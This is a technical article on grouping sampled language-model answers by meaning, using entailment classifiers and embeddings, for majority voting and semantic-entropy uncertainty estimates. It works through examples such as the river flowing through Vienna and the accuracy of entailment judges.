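# Clustering free-text answers by meaning with entailment and embeddings

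## Why paraphrases split the vote

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Software normally picks each token at random, using probabilities from the model, so asking the same question ten times may produce ten different texts. Each of these randomly drawn answers is called a sample. Some samples differ only in wording, and others differ in the facts they state. Clustering by meaning groups the samples that give the same answer, even if their wording differs. People use these groups to pick the answer that most samples give and to judge how far to trust it.

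Voting over samples became standard practice in 2022, when Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model to reason step by step, drew 40 outputs per question, extracted the final answer from each and returned the most frequent one. They expected correct lines of reasoning to converge on one answer while mistakes scattered. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Google's PaLM model scored 56.5% when it always chose the most likely next token and 74.4% with the vote.

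Gains on benchmarks of that sort have since shrunk. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) found that voting over ten samples raised the average score on six short-answer benchmarks from 64.3% to 72.2% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 81.4% to 82.7% for a 70-billion-parameter one. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that voting raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on competition maths from 98% to 99.6%, using about fifteen times as many tokens. This small single-author study is weak evidence about harder questions, because the model already solved nearly every problem without voting and the gain came from only a handful of problems. Voting is still one of the simplest and most widely used ways to spend extra computation on a question, according to *When Self-Consistency Backfires*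 (2026).

Self-consistency extracts answers a₁, …, aₘ from m samples and returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(·) is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The equals sign compares strings of characters, so paraphrases of the same answer count as different answers. Wang and colleagues therefore restricted the method to questions whose answers come from a fixed set. They added that it could in principle extend to open text, given a good measure of whether two answers agree.

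### Ten answers about a river

Suppose someone asks a model which river flows through Vienna and draws ten samples. The correct answer is the Danube.

| Wording of the sample | Votes by exact match | Meaning | Votes by meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the Danube" | 2 | Danube | 5 (with the next two rows) |
| "Danube River" | 2 | Danube | |
| "It is the Danube" | 1 | Danube | |
| "the Rhine" | 4 | Rhine | 4 |
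| "the Elbe" | 1 | Elbe | 1 |

Five of the ten samples gave the right answer, the Danube, but they phrased it three ways. The four samples that named the Rhine all happened to use the same two words, so the Rhine wins by 4 to 2 under exact matching. When the answers are grouped by meaning, the Danube wins by 5 to 4.

If the proportions in the table are the model's true probabilities, drawing more samples only makes the wrong result more certain. A thousand samples will contain about 400 copies of "the Rhine" and about 200 of each of the two most common Danube wordings. If an answer has probability p spread evenly over k wordings, and a rival has probability q and a single wording, exact matching will pick the rival, given enough samples, whenever q is greater than p/k. Exact matching penalizes the answer that people can phrase in more ways, whether or not that answer is true.

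An obvious fix is to clean up the strings before counting votes. Removing "the", "It is" and "River" gives the Danube all five of its votes without any analysis of meaning. Self-consistency already depends on a similar step. For arithmetic, Wang and colleagues took the first number after the words "The answer is". Such rules take little effort and work when the person writing them knows in advance what the answers will look like.

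They break down quickly outside that setting. *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) gives an example from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The question asks how fast a particle's spin oscillates after a magnetic field changes direction, and the answer is γB. Six of ten samples from the model Gemma 2 9B gave that answer, but some spelled out "gamma", some used typesetting code, and some added chatter such as "Wait, let me double-check". All ten samples were distinct strings, so exact voting produced a ten-way tie and the tiebreak chose a wrong answer. Two of the samples scored as wrong may also have been correct, because they read 2μB/ħ, which equals γB if μ stands for the particle's magnetic moment. A tidying rule would have to encode some physics to match those two forms.

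Longer answers split the vote more. *GCoT-Decoding* (2026) does not use majority voting for open-ended tasks because exact string matches are rare. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (Chen, Aksitov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a question whose answer is a list of names, where no two responses contained the same list.

### From samples to cluster sizes

The work divides into four steps, and the river example passes through all of them.

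Clustering requires choosing an answer unit, the part of each sample to compare. It can be a short final answer, a full response or a single claim. The river samples are short enough to compare whole. For maths, Dadamy and Elafifi (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, compare only the final result, since two correct solutions share a result but not the working. For opinions and explanations, they compare the full response because there is nothing shorter to extract.

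The next step, the equivalence judgment, is to decide whether two answer units give the same answer to the question. For example, "the Danube" matches "Danube River" but not "the Rhine". The judge can be a rule, a small classifier, a similarity score or another language model, and the right choice depends on the task. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (2025) matches multiple-choice responses if they select the same option, and maths responses if their final answers are mathematically equal, regardless of the reasoning before them.

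Each judgment covers only a pair of answer units, but voting requires groups, so a third step uses the judgments to form clusters. A cluster is a set of answer units treated as having the same meaning. The river samples form three clusters, of sizes five, four and one. It is often convenient to choose one member, called the representative, to stand for the cluster in comparisons with new answers or as the text shown to the user. "The Danube" could represent the cluster of five.

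The last step uses the cluster sizes to pick an answer or estimate confidence. The answer is the representative of the largest cluster, and the confidence estimate is based on how the samples spread over the clusters.

### What it means for two answers to match

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The Danube and the Wien flow through Vienna" entails "The Danube flows through Vienna", but the second sentence does not entail the first, because it leaves open whether the Wien flows through Vienna. Bidirectional entailment, where each of two texts entails the other, works as a test of whether they mean the same thing. "The Danube flows through Vienna" and "Vienna is a city through which the Danube flows" pass this test. Short answers need to be tested together with their question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large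 language models using semantic entropy*, point out that "Paris" alone entails nothing about France because it is not a statement, but that as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris".

Software for testing entailment existed well before people used it to count votes. A natural language inference (NLI) classifier labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. If the premise is "The Danube flows through Vienna", the classifier should label "A river flows through Vienna" as entailment, "Vienna has a famous opera house" as neutral, and "No river flows through Vienna" as contradiction.

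Embeddings are another way to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. An embedding represents a text as a list of numbers, so software can compare two texts by the angle between their lists. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when the lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Let "the Danube" be (1, 0), "Danube River" (0.8, 0.6) and "the Rhine" (0, 1). Each list has length one as a vector, so the cosine is the sum of the products of matching entries. It is 0.8 for the two Danube wordings, 0 for "the Danube" and "the Rhine", and 0.6 for "Danube River" and "the Rhine". Someone must then choose how similar two answers have to be to count as the same. A cutoff of 0.7 groups only the two Danube wordings, while a cutoff of 0.5 also matches "Danube River" with "the Rhine".

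Whatever the judge, counting votes only makes sense if its verdicts behave like an equivalence relation. Such a relation has three properties:

- It is reflexive: "the Danube" matches itself.
- It is symmetric: if "the Danube" matches "Danube River", then "Danube River" matches "the Danube".
- It is transitive: if "the Danube" matches "Danube River", and "Danube River" matches "It is the Danube", then "the Danube" matches "It is the Danube".

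If a relation is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, it divides any set of answers into classes that do not overlap, so each sample counts as one vote for one class. The self-consistency formula then only needs "aᵢ means the same as a" in place of "aᵢ = a". Embedding similarity with a cutoff is not transitive. In the toy numbers, a cutoff of 0.5 matches "the Danube" to "Danube River" and "Danube River" to "the Rhine", but does not match "the Danube" to "the Rhine".

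In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) trace the idea of defining paraphrase through entailment to Peter Culicover's 1968 work on paraphrase and retrieving information from stored text. In language processing, they cite Padó and colleagues, who used entailment to score machine translations in 2009, and a 2010 survey by Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis. Chen and colleagues describe earlier code-generation methods that counted votes by meaning. These methods ran every sampled program on the same inputs, clustered the programs whose outputs agreed, and returned one from the largest cluster.

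Kuhn and colleagues combined the two lines of work for free text. They sampled several answers to a question, clustered the ones that entailed each other when read with the question, and measured how widely the samples spread over the clusters. They wanted to detect unreliable answers, not to choose one. Dadamy and Elafifi later used the same kind of clustering to choose an answer, and they claim no novelty for the method.

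### Splits and merges

Methods for deciding whether two answers mean the same thing make two kinds of error. One is a false split, which places answers with the same meaning in different clusters. Exact matching does this in the Danube example, and more sophisticated methods do it too. Farquhar and colleagues report a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, where their system separated "in 1998" from "on 1 October 1998". The split was strictly defensible, since the full date entails the year but not vice versa, but the difference probably did not matter for that question.

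A false merge places answers with different meanings in one cluster. For example, a judge might group the Danube with the Rhine because both are European rivers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a blog post from OATML, the Oxford machine learning group behind the paper of the same name, gives a real case. When asked which part of the body encephalitis inflames, a model answered "brain" in some samples and "central nervous system" in others, and the system treated these as the same answer. They would be close enough in many conversations, but here the difference determines whether the answer is correct.

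### Two uses for the sizes

Picking the largest cluster can only return an answer the model has already produced. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions with 16 responses each. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 responses was correct in 87.7% of cases. When the vote was wrong, a correct answer was present only 43% of the time, so better counting could not have fixed most of the errors. Grouping by meaning also doesn't help when the samples already agree. Dadamy and Elafifi found that on open-ended prompts, nearly all 64 samples from a small model fell into one cluster, and voting added at most 0.30 points on a ten-point quality scale. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* stresses that if the model's most likely answer is wrong, extra samples only make the vote more likely to choose it.

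The simplest measure of confidence is the top-cluster share, the fraction of samples in the largest cluster. For the river question, grouping by meaning gives a share of 0.5, while exact matching gives 0.4 and picks the wrong river. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed, uses the whole distribution of samples over clusters and is zero when all samples share one meaning. OATML explains that samples should be grouped first because a model may be wording one answer in many ways or giving many different answers, and raw variation in the text doesn't show which.

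Researchers usually evaluate such a score by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect score has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Kuhn and colleagues reverse this definition in one sentence, making the correct answer the more uncertain one, but Farquhar and colleagues state it correctly.

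Suppose a model answers five questions, and uncertainty is one minus the top cluster's share of the samples. The three correct answers have uncertainties of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 (the last is the river question), and the two wrong answers have 0.6 and 0.3. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs of one wrong and one right answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The exception pairs the river question with the wrong answer at 0.3, where seven of ten samples agreed on something false. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method targets answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and does not help when a model is consistently wrong.

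## Deciding what counts as the same answer

Before any tool compares two answers, someone has to decide which differences between them matter. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that this choice is important because measures such as semantic entropy use only how the sampled answers are distributed across the classes it creates. If the criterion for sameness is too strict or too loose for the question, later steps cannot correct the error.

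The right relation for the same answers can depend on who is asking. Suppose one of the ten river samples had named the Danube Canal, a regulated arm of the Danube that runs through central Vienna. A tourist asking about the city's famous river would probably count that answer as the Danube, but a boat captain planning a route would not.

### The question sets the level of detail

In the BSkyB example, an overly strict rule led the system to flag a correct answer. Farquhar and colleagues print three samples, all from Meta's model Llama 2 Chat 70B. One gave only the year of the launch, 1998, and two gave the full date, so the rule put them in separate clusters and the top cluster's share fell from 100% to two thirds. The system then flagged the answer as a likely confabulation, the researchers' term for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it changes from one sample to the next.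 Entropy computed over the raw wording usually does worse than semantic entropy, but it classified this answer correctly, probably because the three sentences were nearly identical.

Farquhar and colleagues blame overly sensitive clustering, but add that separating a full date from a year alone would be right in some contexts. Someone who asks "When was the service launched?" may need the year for a timeline or the exact day to plan an anniversary, and the wording of the question doesn't show which.

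Their other example, about the cancer drug sotorasib, is the opposite case. Asked for the drug's target, a model sometimes correctly answered KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly answered KRAS G12D. KRAS is a protein, and the code after it describes a mutation in which the building block glycine (G) at position 12 is replaced by cysteine (C) or aspartate (D). Sotorasib works by bonding to that cysteine, which the G12D form lacks. The two answers differ by only one letter, but a rule that merged them would hide the kind of variation that semantic entropy is meant to detect.

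Even here the verdict depends on the question, as the table shows for both pairs.

| Question | Answers to compare | Same answer? |
|---|---|---|
| In which year did BSkyB launch its digital service? | "1998" and "1 October 1998" | Yes |
| On which date did BSkyB launch its digital service? | "1998" and "1 October 1998" | No, the first is incomplete |
| Which protein does sotorasib act on? | "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" | Yes, both name KRAS |
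| Which mutant form of KRAS does sotorasib act on? | "KRAS G12C" and "KRAS G12D" | No |

When the judge decides how much detail matters, its decisions can be inconsistent. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a question about which sector of construction covers refineries and power plants. Two samples said the industrial sector and one said the heavy industrial sector, and the system put all three in one cluster. Strictly speaking, one answer is more specific than the others, as in the BSkyB case, but there the system separated the answers.

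### Writing the rule down

A written rule makes the choice visible and consistent across questions. *Calibrated?* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) studies whether mentioning a patient's sexual orientation or religion changes a model's accuracy and confidence on medical exam questions. In the main experiments, each question came with four options, so the exam's writers had already decided which answers counted as different. In a smaller experiment, Testoni and Calixto removed the options and had to decide this themselves.

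They had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, group all the answers to a question in one pass. Two answers belonged together if they expressed the same core clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, mechanism, management plan, drug or drug class, even if one gave more detail. Answers that named different diagnoses, mechanisms, drugs or drug classes, or clearly incompatible plans, went in separate groups. Under this rule, "ceftriaxone" and "a third-generation cephalosporin" (the class of antibiotics that includes ceftriaxone) count as one answer. Strict bidirectional entailment would separate them, as it separated the date from the year.

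The rule still gives conflicting instructions for some pairs of answers. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime are different drugs in the same class, so one line of the prompt merges them and another separates them. GPT-5-mini could therefore resolve the conflict differently from one question to the next.

It is safer to choose a value that the question requires, such as the year, the drug class or the mutant form, and to count two answers as the same if their values are equal. Equality is reflexive, symmetric and transitive, so the clusters cannot overlap. Merging each drug with the name of its class but keeping two named drugs apart can produce overlapping clusters. The class name matches both drugs, which don't match each other, so the relation is not transitive. "In 1998" causes the same problem if one sample gives 1 October 1998 and another gives 3 November 1998.

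Testoni and Calixto acknowledge that several partitions may be valid, depending on phrasing and level of abstraction, but argue that semantic entropy needs only a reasonable one. This is plausible for their purpose of comparing the same model on two versions of a question under one clustering rule. The argument is weaker if someone reads the score as an absolute level of confidence. If five of ten sampled answers are ceftriaxone and five are cefotaxime, the top-cluster share is 1 when clusters are drug classes and 0.5 when they are individual drugs.

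To check the grouping, they inspected 50 randomly chosen clusters and confirmed that the responses in each were similar. This check can catch false merges but not false splits, which only show up when someone compares different clusters. An intensive care clinician also reviewed the pipeline and agreed with GPT-5-mini on 89% of the answers, but the clinician was judging whether answers were correct, not whether the clusters were right.

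Grading also needs a rule for when two answers are the same, because it compares an answer with a reference. If this rule differs from the one used for clustering, a confidence score can look bad for reasons unrelated to the model. In the BSkyB case, a comparison with the reference answer would allow the missing day, but the clustering penalised it. Testoni and Calixto graded one randomly chosen response per cluster and applied its grade to the whole cluster. This saves work, but a false merge then also produces wrong grades. *Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* avoids the mismatch by using one equivalence check for both clustering and grading. This was easy because the study covers only multiple-choice and maths questions, where ordinary code can check whether two answers are equal.

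### Choosing the answer unit

A rule for matching answers can be applied to a short final answer extracted from each response, if the question has one and the rest of the response is working or chatter. However, the extraction can pick out the wrong text. Ahmed and Elafifi, in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale*, take the contents of the last box that a model draws around its result, or the last number in the response if there is no box. If the question asks how many apples someone has and the response ends "so she has 12 apples, enough for 3 children", this fallback returns 3. Google's Gemma 2 2B boxed its answer in only about 30% of maths samples, so most of its extracted answers came from the fallback, and Ahmed and Elafifi treat its accuracy as a lower bound.

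Extracting the answer can fail even with multiple choice. Testoni and Calixto asked for a single letter in square brackets and drew ten samples per question. For Llama 3.1 8B, their pattern found a letter in at least half of the samples on only 91% of the questions. The alternative is to ask for short answers. Farquhar and colleagues asked for a single brief but complete sentence and got answers averaging 96 characters, short enough to compare whole.

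Comparing full responses, the usual choice for opinions and advice, can group answers that share a format but differ in content. Ahmed and Elafifi give the example of the prompt "Should I buy a horse?". All 64 samples opened with the same framing but listed different factors, and 98% landed in one cluster. That grouping is fair if the user wants the general drift of the advice, but it hides the differences if the user wants to know which costs to plan for. Ahmed and Elafifi warn that, for this reason, their figures overstate how much the samples agree in content.

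Long responses can also exceed the encoder's input limit. The encoder that Ahmed and Elafifi used to turn responses into embeddings accepts 384 tokens, and 42% of the Llama answers and 46% of the Gemma answers were longer, so the comparison left out their endings. A rerun with an encoder that accepts 8,192 tokens changed the quality scores by an average of 0.06 points on a ten-point scale, and by 0.30 at most. Truncation therefore didn't explain their results, though it might matter when the crucial fact comes last.

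For a passage that makes many factual statements, the best unit to compare is usually a single claim. Two biographies may agree on a person's birthplace but disagree on the profession, so a single verdict on the whole texts isn't very useful. Resampling the passage sentence by sentence doesn't help either. Farquhar and colleagues found that a resampled sentence often covers a different topic, such as family one time and profession the next. This variation reflects uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than about the facts themselves.

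Their solution starts from the claims and works backwards to questions. They tested it on FactualBio, a dataset they built by having GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little detailed coverage elsewhere. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model breaks each biography into separate factual claims. This produced 150 claims, and the researchers agreed with the breakdown every time. They labelled each claim by hand and found 45 of them false.
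2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim could answer. It sees the biography up to that point and has instructions to avoid yes-or-no questions and to keep the claim's specific facts out of the wording.
3. GPT-4, which wrote the biography, answers each question three times in as few words as possible.
4. The three fresh answers and the original claim form clusters by meaning, and the software computes semantic entropy over those four items.
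5. The average entropy over the six questions is the claim's uncertainty score.

Including the original claim in step 4 ties the score to what the biography stated. It also helps when a question has drifted from its source, because the fresh answers may agree with each other about something else, which leaves the claim in a cluster of its own.

The entropy of a set of clusters is −Σ p ln p, where p is each cluster's share of the items. For four items, a claim and three answers, the entropy is 0 if all four agree and 1.39 if all four differ. It is 0.56 if the three answers agree with each other but not with the claim, and also 0.56 if two answers support the claim and one does not. The score therefore does not distinguish a claim that the model contradicts every time from one that it supports two times out of three.

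Averaging also makes the score sensitive to the quality of the questions. Suppose a claim contains one false detail and only one of the six questions asks about it. Even if all four items differ on that question, the average is only 0.23 when they agree on the other five. A true claim with one stray answer to each question scores 0.56, so it looks less reliable than the false one. Farquhar and colleagues report that the questions sometimes miss obvious aspects of a claim, and that question writing is the main source of errors in the procedure. They ask for six questions partly to improve coverage.

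The matching rule in step 4 is looser than bidirectional entailment. Farquhar and colleagues used an NLI classifier that tended to miss matches, so they counted two items as the same if at least one entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. The looser rule is useful here because a claim such as "She was born in Leeds in 1950" entails the short answer "Leeds", but "Leeds" does not entail the claim. However, the rule is not transitive, since "Leeds" would also match a claim that she was born in Leeds in 1960, which contradicts the first claim.

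The procedure beat two baselines at picking out false claims. One asked GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true. The other, a version of P(True), first showed GPT-4 the fresh answers and then asked the same question ten times. When each method withheld the claims it rated least reliable, the remaining claims were more accurate with semantic entropy up to the point where 20% were withheld, after which P(True) did slightly better. The evidence comes from one model and 45 false claims. The procedure also needs 18 fresh answers per claim, or 2,700 for the whole set, before any comparison begins.

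### Hedges, refusals, lists and numbers

Whatever the unit, some answers don't fit neatly into any cluster, and hedged answers are the easiest case. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) prompts a language model to ignore expressions of doubt and group responses by their core meaning. In its worked example, "I guess Paris is the capital of France" is grouped with "Paris is the capital city of France", and a response naming Berlin gets its own cluster. This is clearly right for choosing an answer, since both responses in the first cluster name Paris. But it discards evidence about confidence, because ten samples that all begin "I guess" get the same top-cluster share as ten flat assertions. Counting the hedges separately would keep that evidence.

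Refusals are more dangerous because they cluster together. If all ten samples amount to "I don't know", they form a single cluster with zero entropy, and the score indicates full confidence even though the model hasn't answered. In the biography experiment, Farquhar and colleagues set the uncertainty to its maximum if more than half of the answers contained "not available", "not provided", "unknown" or "unclear". They added this rule because GPT-4 often declined to answer, which they had not commonly seen from the other models. The rule is crude because correct answers can contain the same words. *Beowulf*'s author is unknown, and a model that said so every time would get the highest possible uncertainty.

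Partial answers need a rule as well. "KRAS" is a true but incomplete answer to a question about which mutant form sotorasib targets. It is compatible with both G12C and G12D, so adding it to either cluster would count it as support for a mutation it doesn't name. Putting it in its own cluster avoids this but lowers the top cluster's share, even if the model was only being brief. If many samples are incomplete in this way, it is often better to reword the question to ask for the missing detail and sample again.

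An answer that offers alternatives, such as "ceftriaxone or cefotaxime", is also hard to place because it matches two clusters and each sample has only one vote. The grader that Testoni and Calixto used would normally accept it if either drug was the expected answer and the other was clinically acceptable. But in clustering, it should go in a cluster of its own unless the rule groups answers by drug class, which makes the two drugs the same answer.

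When answers are lists, the result depends heavily on whether whole lists or single items are compared. Suppose eight samples each list Austria's eight neighbours, and each omits a different one. No two lists match, so the top-cluster share is one eighth, which suggests that the model is guessing. But each country appears in seven of the eight samples. Treating every item as a separate claim shows this agreement and allows a vote on each country. Comparing whole lists makes sense only when one missing item makes the whole answer unusable, as with the steps needed to shut down a machine. In either case, the rule should specify whether order matters.

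*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf NLI models frequently fail to match a numeral with the same number in words, and often treat nearby dates as equal. The remedy for dates is to convert each one to a standard year-month-day form and compare only the parts that the reference answer specifies. If the reference is just a year, any date within that year counts as a match, which would settle the BSkyB case. However, someone clustering answers to a new question has no reference answer, so the level of detail has to come from the question.

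Software should likewise convert quantities with units, such as 5 km and 5,000 m, to one unit before comparing them. Rounded values are harder to compare. With a tolerance of 5%, 100 matches 104 and 104 matches 108, but 100 does not match 108. Rounding every value to the nearest ten and then testing for equality avoids this inconsistency, but it separates 104 from 106. The rounding step should be wide enough that the model's own rounding seldom moves an answer across a boundary.

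### When meaning is the wrong test

Asking whether one output entails another makes little sense when the outputs are not statements. In function calling, for example, a language model writes a command for other software to run, such as computing the area of a triangle with base 10 and height 5. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (Ye, Aichberger and colleagues, 2026) examines whether uncertainty scores can flag wrong commands before they run, since some mistakes, such as a wrong bank transfer, may be impossible to undo.

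Ye and colleagues first clustered the commands with an NLI classifier, as earlier work on semantic entropy had done. With the model Qwen2.5 7B on a set of 1,000 requests, the resulting score had an AUROC of 0.60, not far above chance, while exact string matching reached 0.75. The classifier also added hours of processing. This experiment covered one model and one set of requests, and they present it as a diagnostic experiment, not a full evaluation, but the gap is wide and their explanation is convincing. They argue that two commands are equivalent if they call the same function with equivalent inputs, whatever their texts appear to imply. For example, a command to divide 19 by 53 and one to divide 53 by 19 contain the same words and numbers, but they give different results because the numerator and denominator are swapped.

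Exact matching has the opposite fault, since it separates commands that list the same labelled inputs in a different order. Ye and colleagues had software parse each command into a syntax tree, a structured record of the function and its inputs, and compared the records without regard to order. This raised the AUROC on the combined requests from 0.72 to 0.74, averaged over eight models, and helped on eight of the ten sets of requests. The gain is small, but parsing takes very little computation, far less than running a classifier on every pair.

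Even with better matching, clustering did worse on this task than a simpler score, which adds up how improbable each token was in a single output and reached 0.76. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a lack of variety in the samples. Tokens had an average probability of 0.97 on function calls, compared with 0.71 on ordinary factual questions, and the samples formed 3.4 clusters on average instead of 6.4. In one case, Qwen2.5 7B added an input that did not belong, and all its samples repeated the mistake, differing only in the style of quotation mark. A correct rule puts all of those samples in one cluster, so semantic entropy is zero even though the command is wrong.

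## Testing whether two answers entail each other

Function calls are unusual because they are instructions. Most answers to factual questions are statements, or become statements when someone reads them together with the question. For these, the usual test of sameness is bidirectional entailment, which Kuhn and colleagues believe they were the first to use for matching answers to the same question. The test takes two answers and has four steps:

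1. Put the question in front of each answer.
2. Ask a judge whether the first text entails the second. The verdict is entailment, neutral or contradiction.
3. Swap the texts and ask again.
4. Count the answers as the same only if both verdicts are entailment.

In the river example, "the Danube" and "Danube River" match, because each entails the other when the question comes before both. "The Danube and the Wien" does not match "the Danube", because the longer answer entails the shorter one but the verdict in the other direction is neutral. "The Danube" and "the Rhine" should contradict each other in both directions, since the question asks for a single river.

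The first step is included because a short answer such as "Paris" asserts nothing without its question. The question also determines what a short answer refers to. Kuhn and colleagues give "Thomas Edison" and "Edison" as two wordings of one answer. Read alone, "Edison" could be a relative or the town in New Jersey, so "Thomas Edison" entails "Edison" but not the reverse. If the question is who invented the phonograph, both answers name the same man.

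Sometimes including the question reverses the verdict on whether two answers agree. For example, "No" on its own looks like a denial of "You can get there by boat", but the two agree when the question is "Is it impossible to reach Vienna by boat?"

Ten samples with ten different wordings make 45 pairs, and testing each pair in both directions takes up to 90 entailment tests. The number is usually smaller, because identical strings match without a test and each new answer is compared with only one member of each existing cluster. Kuhn and colleagues found an average of 3.89 clusters among ten samples on trivia questions that the model answered wrongly, and 1.89 on those it answered correctly.

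### Two kinds of judge

The verdicts can come from an NLI classifier or from a general language model. Kuhn and colleagues used a version of Microsoft's DeBERTa-large classifier trained on MNLI (Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference), a large set of English sentence pairs that people labelled as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The classifier's input is the question and one answer, a separator, then the question and the other answer. It returns a probability for each label, and the most probable label is the verdict. Kuhn and colleagues argue that one comparison takes less time than generating a single token, because the classifier is much smaller than the model that wrote the answers.

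Classifiers with similar names can behave differently. The model card *DeBERTa-v3 (large) fine-tuned to Multi-NLI (MNLI)* describes a classifier that was trained on all three labels and then had its neutral output removed. It gives only probabilities of entailment and contradiction, so two unrelated answers must be classed as one or the other. The card also says the model predicts whether the second text supports the first, which is the reverse of the usual order. This makes no difference if a program requires entailment in both directions, but a program that checks only one would misinterpret the direction of the result.

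Farquhar and colleagues used a language model for most of their experiments. Their prompt states the question once, lists the two answers, and asks "Does Possible Answer 1 semantically entail Possible Answer 2?" The model must reply with one of the three labels. The software then sends the prompt again with the answers swapped.

They considered DeBERTa-large, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for this job and chose GPT-3.5 because its judgments agreed well with those of human raters and because it led to good detection of confabulations. Only the agreement with raters bears directly on whether the judgments are correct. A model that makes systematic errors about meaning can still help detect wrong answers if those errors fall mostly on questions the answering model gets wrong.

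For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used the DeBERTa classifier to test entailment because it gave a higher AUROC on the training data than the alternatives. This did not surprise them, because the claims and the fresh answers were both short. They chose the entailment method separately for each task by trying the candidates on data from that task.

OpenAI has since retired GPT-3.5, so anyone repeating the work needs another judge. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o-mini with the same prompt. Farquhar and colleagues found agreement between GPT-3.5 and their raters, but that is little evidence that another model would agree with them, so a replacement needs to be checked separately.

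Details of the code can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Detecting LLM confabulations with semantic entropy*, Joshua Schrier rebuilt the method with GPT-4o and published the code and its output. His program counts a reply as entailment only if the whole reply is the word "entailment". A judge that added a full stop or an explanation would fail every comparison, and each answer would get its own cluster. GPT-4o seems to have kept to the format. When asked which university is closest to Arthur Avenue in the Bronx, it named Fordham ten times in three wordings, and the program put all ten answers in one cluster.

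Schrier also ran the judge at temperature 1, the setting he used for sampling the answers. Temperature controls how random a model's choice of tokens is, and at 1 the software uses the model's own probabilities. The method needs random sampling for the answers, but in the judge it can give the same pair different verdicts on different runs. A temperature at or near zero makes the verdicts much more repeatable.

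Released software does not always run the test as the papers describe it. In LM-Polygraph, a library of uncertainty measures for language models, *Source code for lm_polygraph.stat_calculators.semantic_matrix* removes duplicate samples and runs DeBERTa on every ordered pair of the remaining texts, including each text paired with itself. Ten distinct answers therefore take 100 comparisons. The code stores each pair's entailment and contradiction probabilities and its most likely label, and later code decides which pairs count as the same. The semantic_matrix code never adds the question, so DeBERTa compares one-word answers without that context.

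### How often the verdicts are right

Kuhn and colleagues checked their classifier by hand on answers sampled from a 13-billion-parameter model. They labelled 300 cases from TriviaQA, which contains trivia questions, and 300 from CoQA, which contains questions about a supplied passage. The classifier agreed with their labels 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.3% on CoQA. The main text gives 95.5% for CoQA, but that is probably a slip, because 286 correct out of 300 is 95.3% and 287 is 95.7%.

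These figures are encouraging, but accuracy can look high when most pairs match. For the largest model in the study, the classifier sorted ten answers to a CoQA question into about 1.4 clusters on average. If nine of ten answers agree and one differs, 36 of the 45 pairs match, so a judge that always declared a match would be right 80% of the time. Kuhn and colleagues report only overall accuracy, not how many errors were false splits and how many were false merges. They also don't say how many of the 300 pairs matched.

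The classifier's accuracy also depends on the text the model produces. When Kuhn and colleagues raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, the classifier was right on only 61 of 100 cases they labelled. Many of the answers at that temperature were nonsensical combinations of words from the passage. Such answers have no clear meaning, so even a person has little basis for judging whether two of them match.

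On CoQA, semantic entropy did better than a length-adjusted entropy of the raw wording at lower temperatures but worse at high ones. Both measures worked best at a temperature of 0.5. Farquhar and colleagues later sampled at temperature 1 but limited each token to the 50 most likely choices, and among those to the most likely ones that together held 90% of the probability. These limits probably keep out most incoherent answers. Someone who raises the temperature to get more varied answers should label a new batch of pairs, because a check on samples drawn at a lower temperature no longer applies.

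McCabe and colleagues ran a more recent check with newer judges. They had GPT-4-turbo write questions with several acceptable answers each, such as "Name a continent on Earth". A person removed duplicates and questions with only one acceptable answer, leaving 131 questions. They drew 100 answers to each question from GPT-4o-mini and had one person sort the answers by meaning. They then clustered the same answers with two judges, GPT-4o-mini with the prompt above and a newer DeBERTa classifier that did not see the question. The table shows the share of answer pairs on which each judge's clusters agreed with the person's, averaged over questions.

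| Judge | Questions where the person found several meanings | Questions where the person found one meaning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, with the question | 84% | 80% |
| DeBERTa classifier, without the question | 85% | 89% |

The right-hand column is easier to interpret because, when all the answers to a question share one meaning, the only possible error is a false split. So GPT-4o-mini separated about 20% of the pairs that belonged together, and the classifier about 11%. Other measures of agreement in the study favoured GPT-4o-mini on some comparisons, and McCabe and colleagues conclude that the two judges perform about equally well. They chose the classifier without the question for the rest of their work because it costs less.

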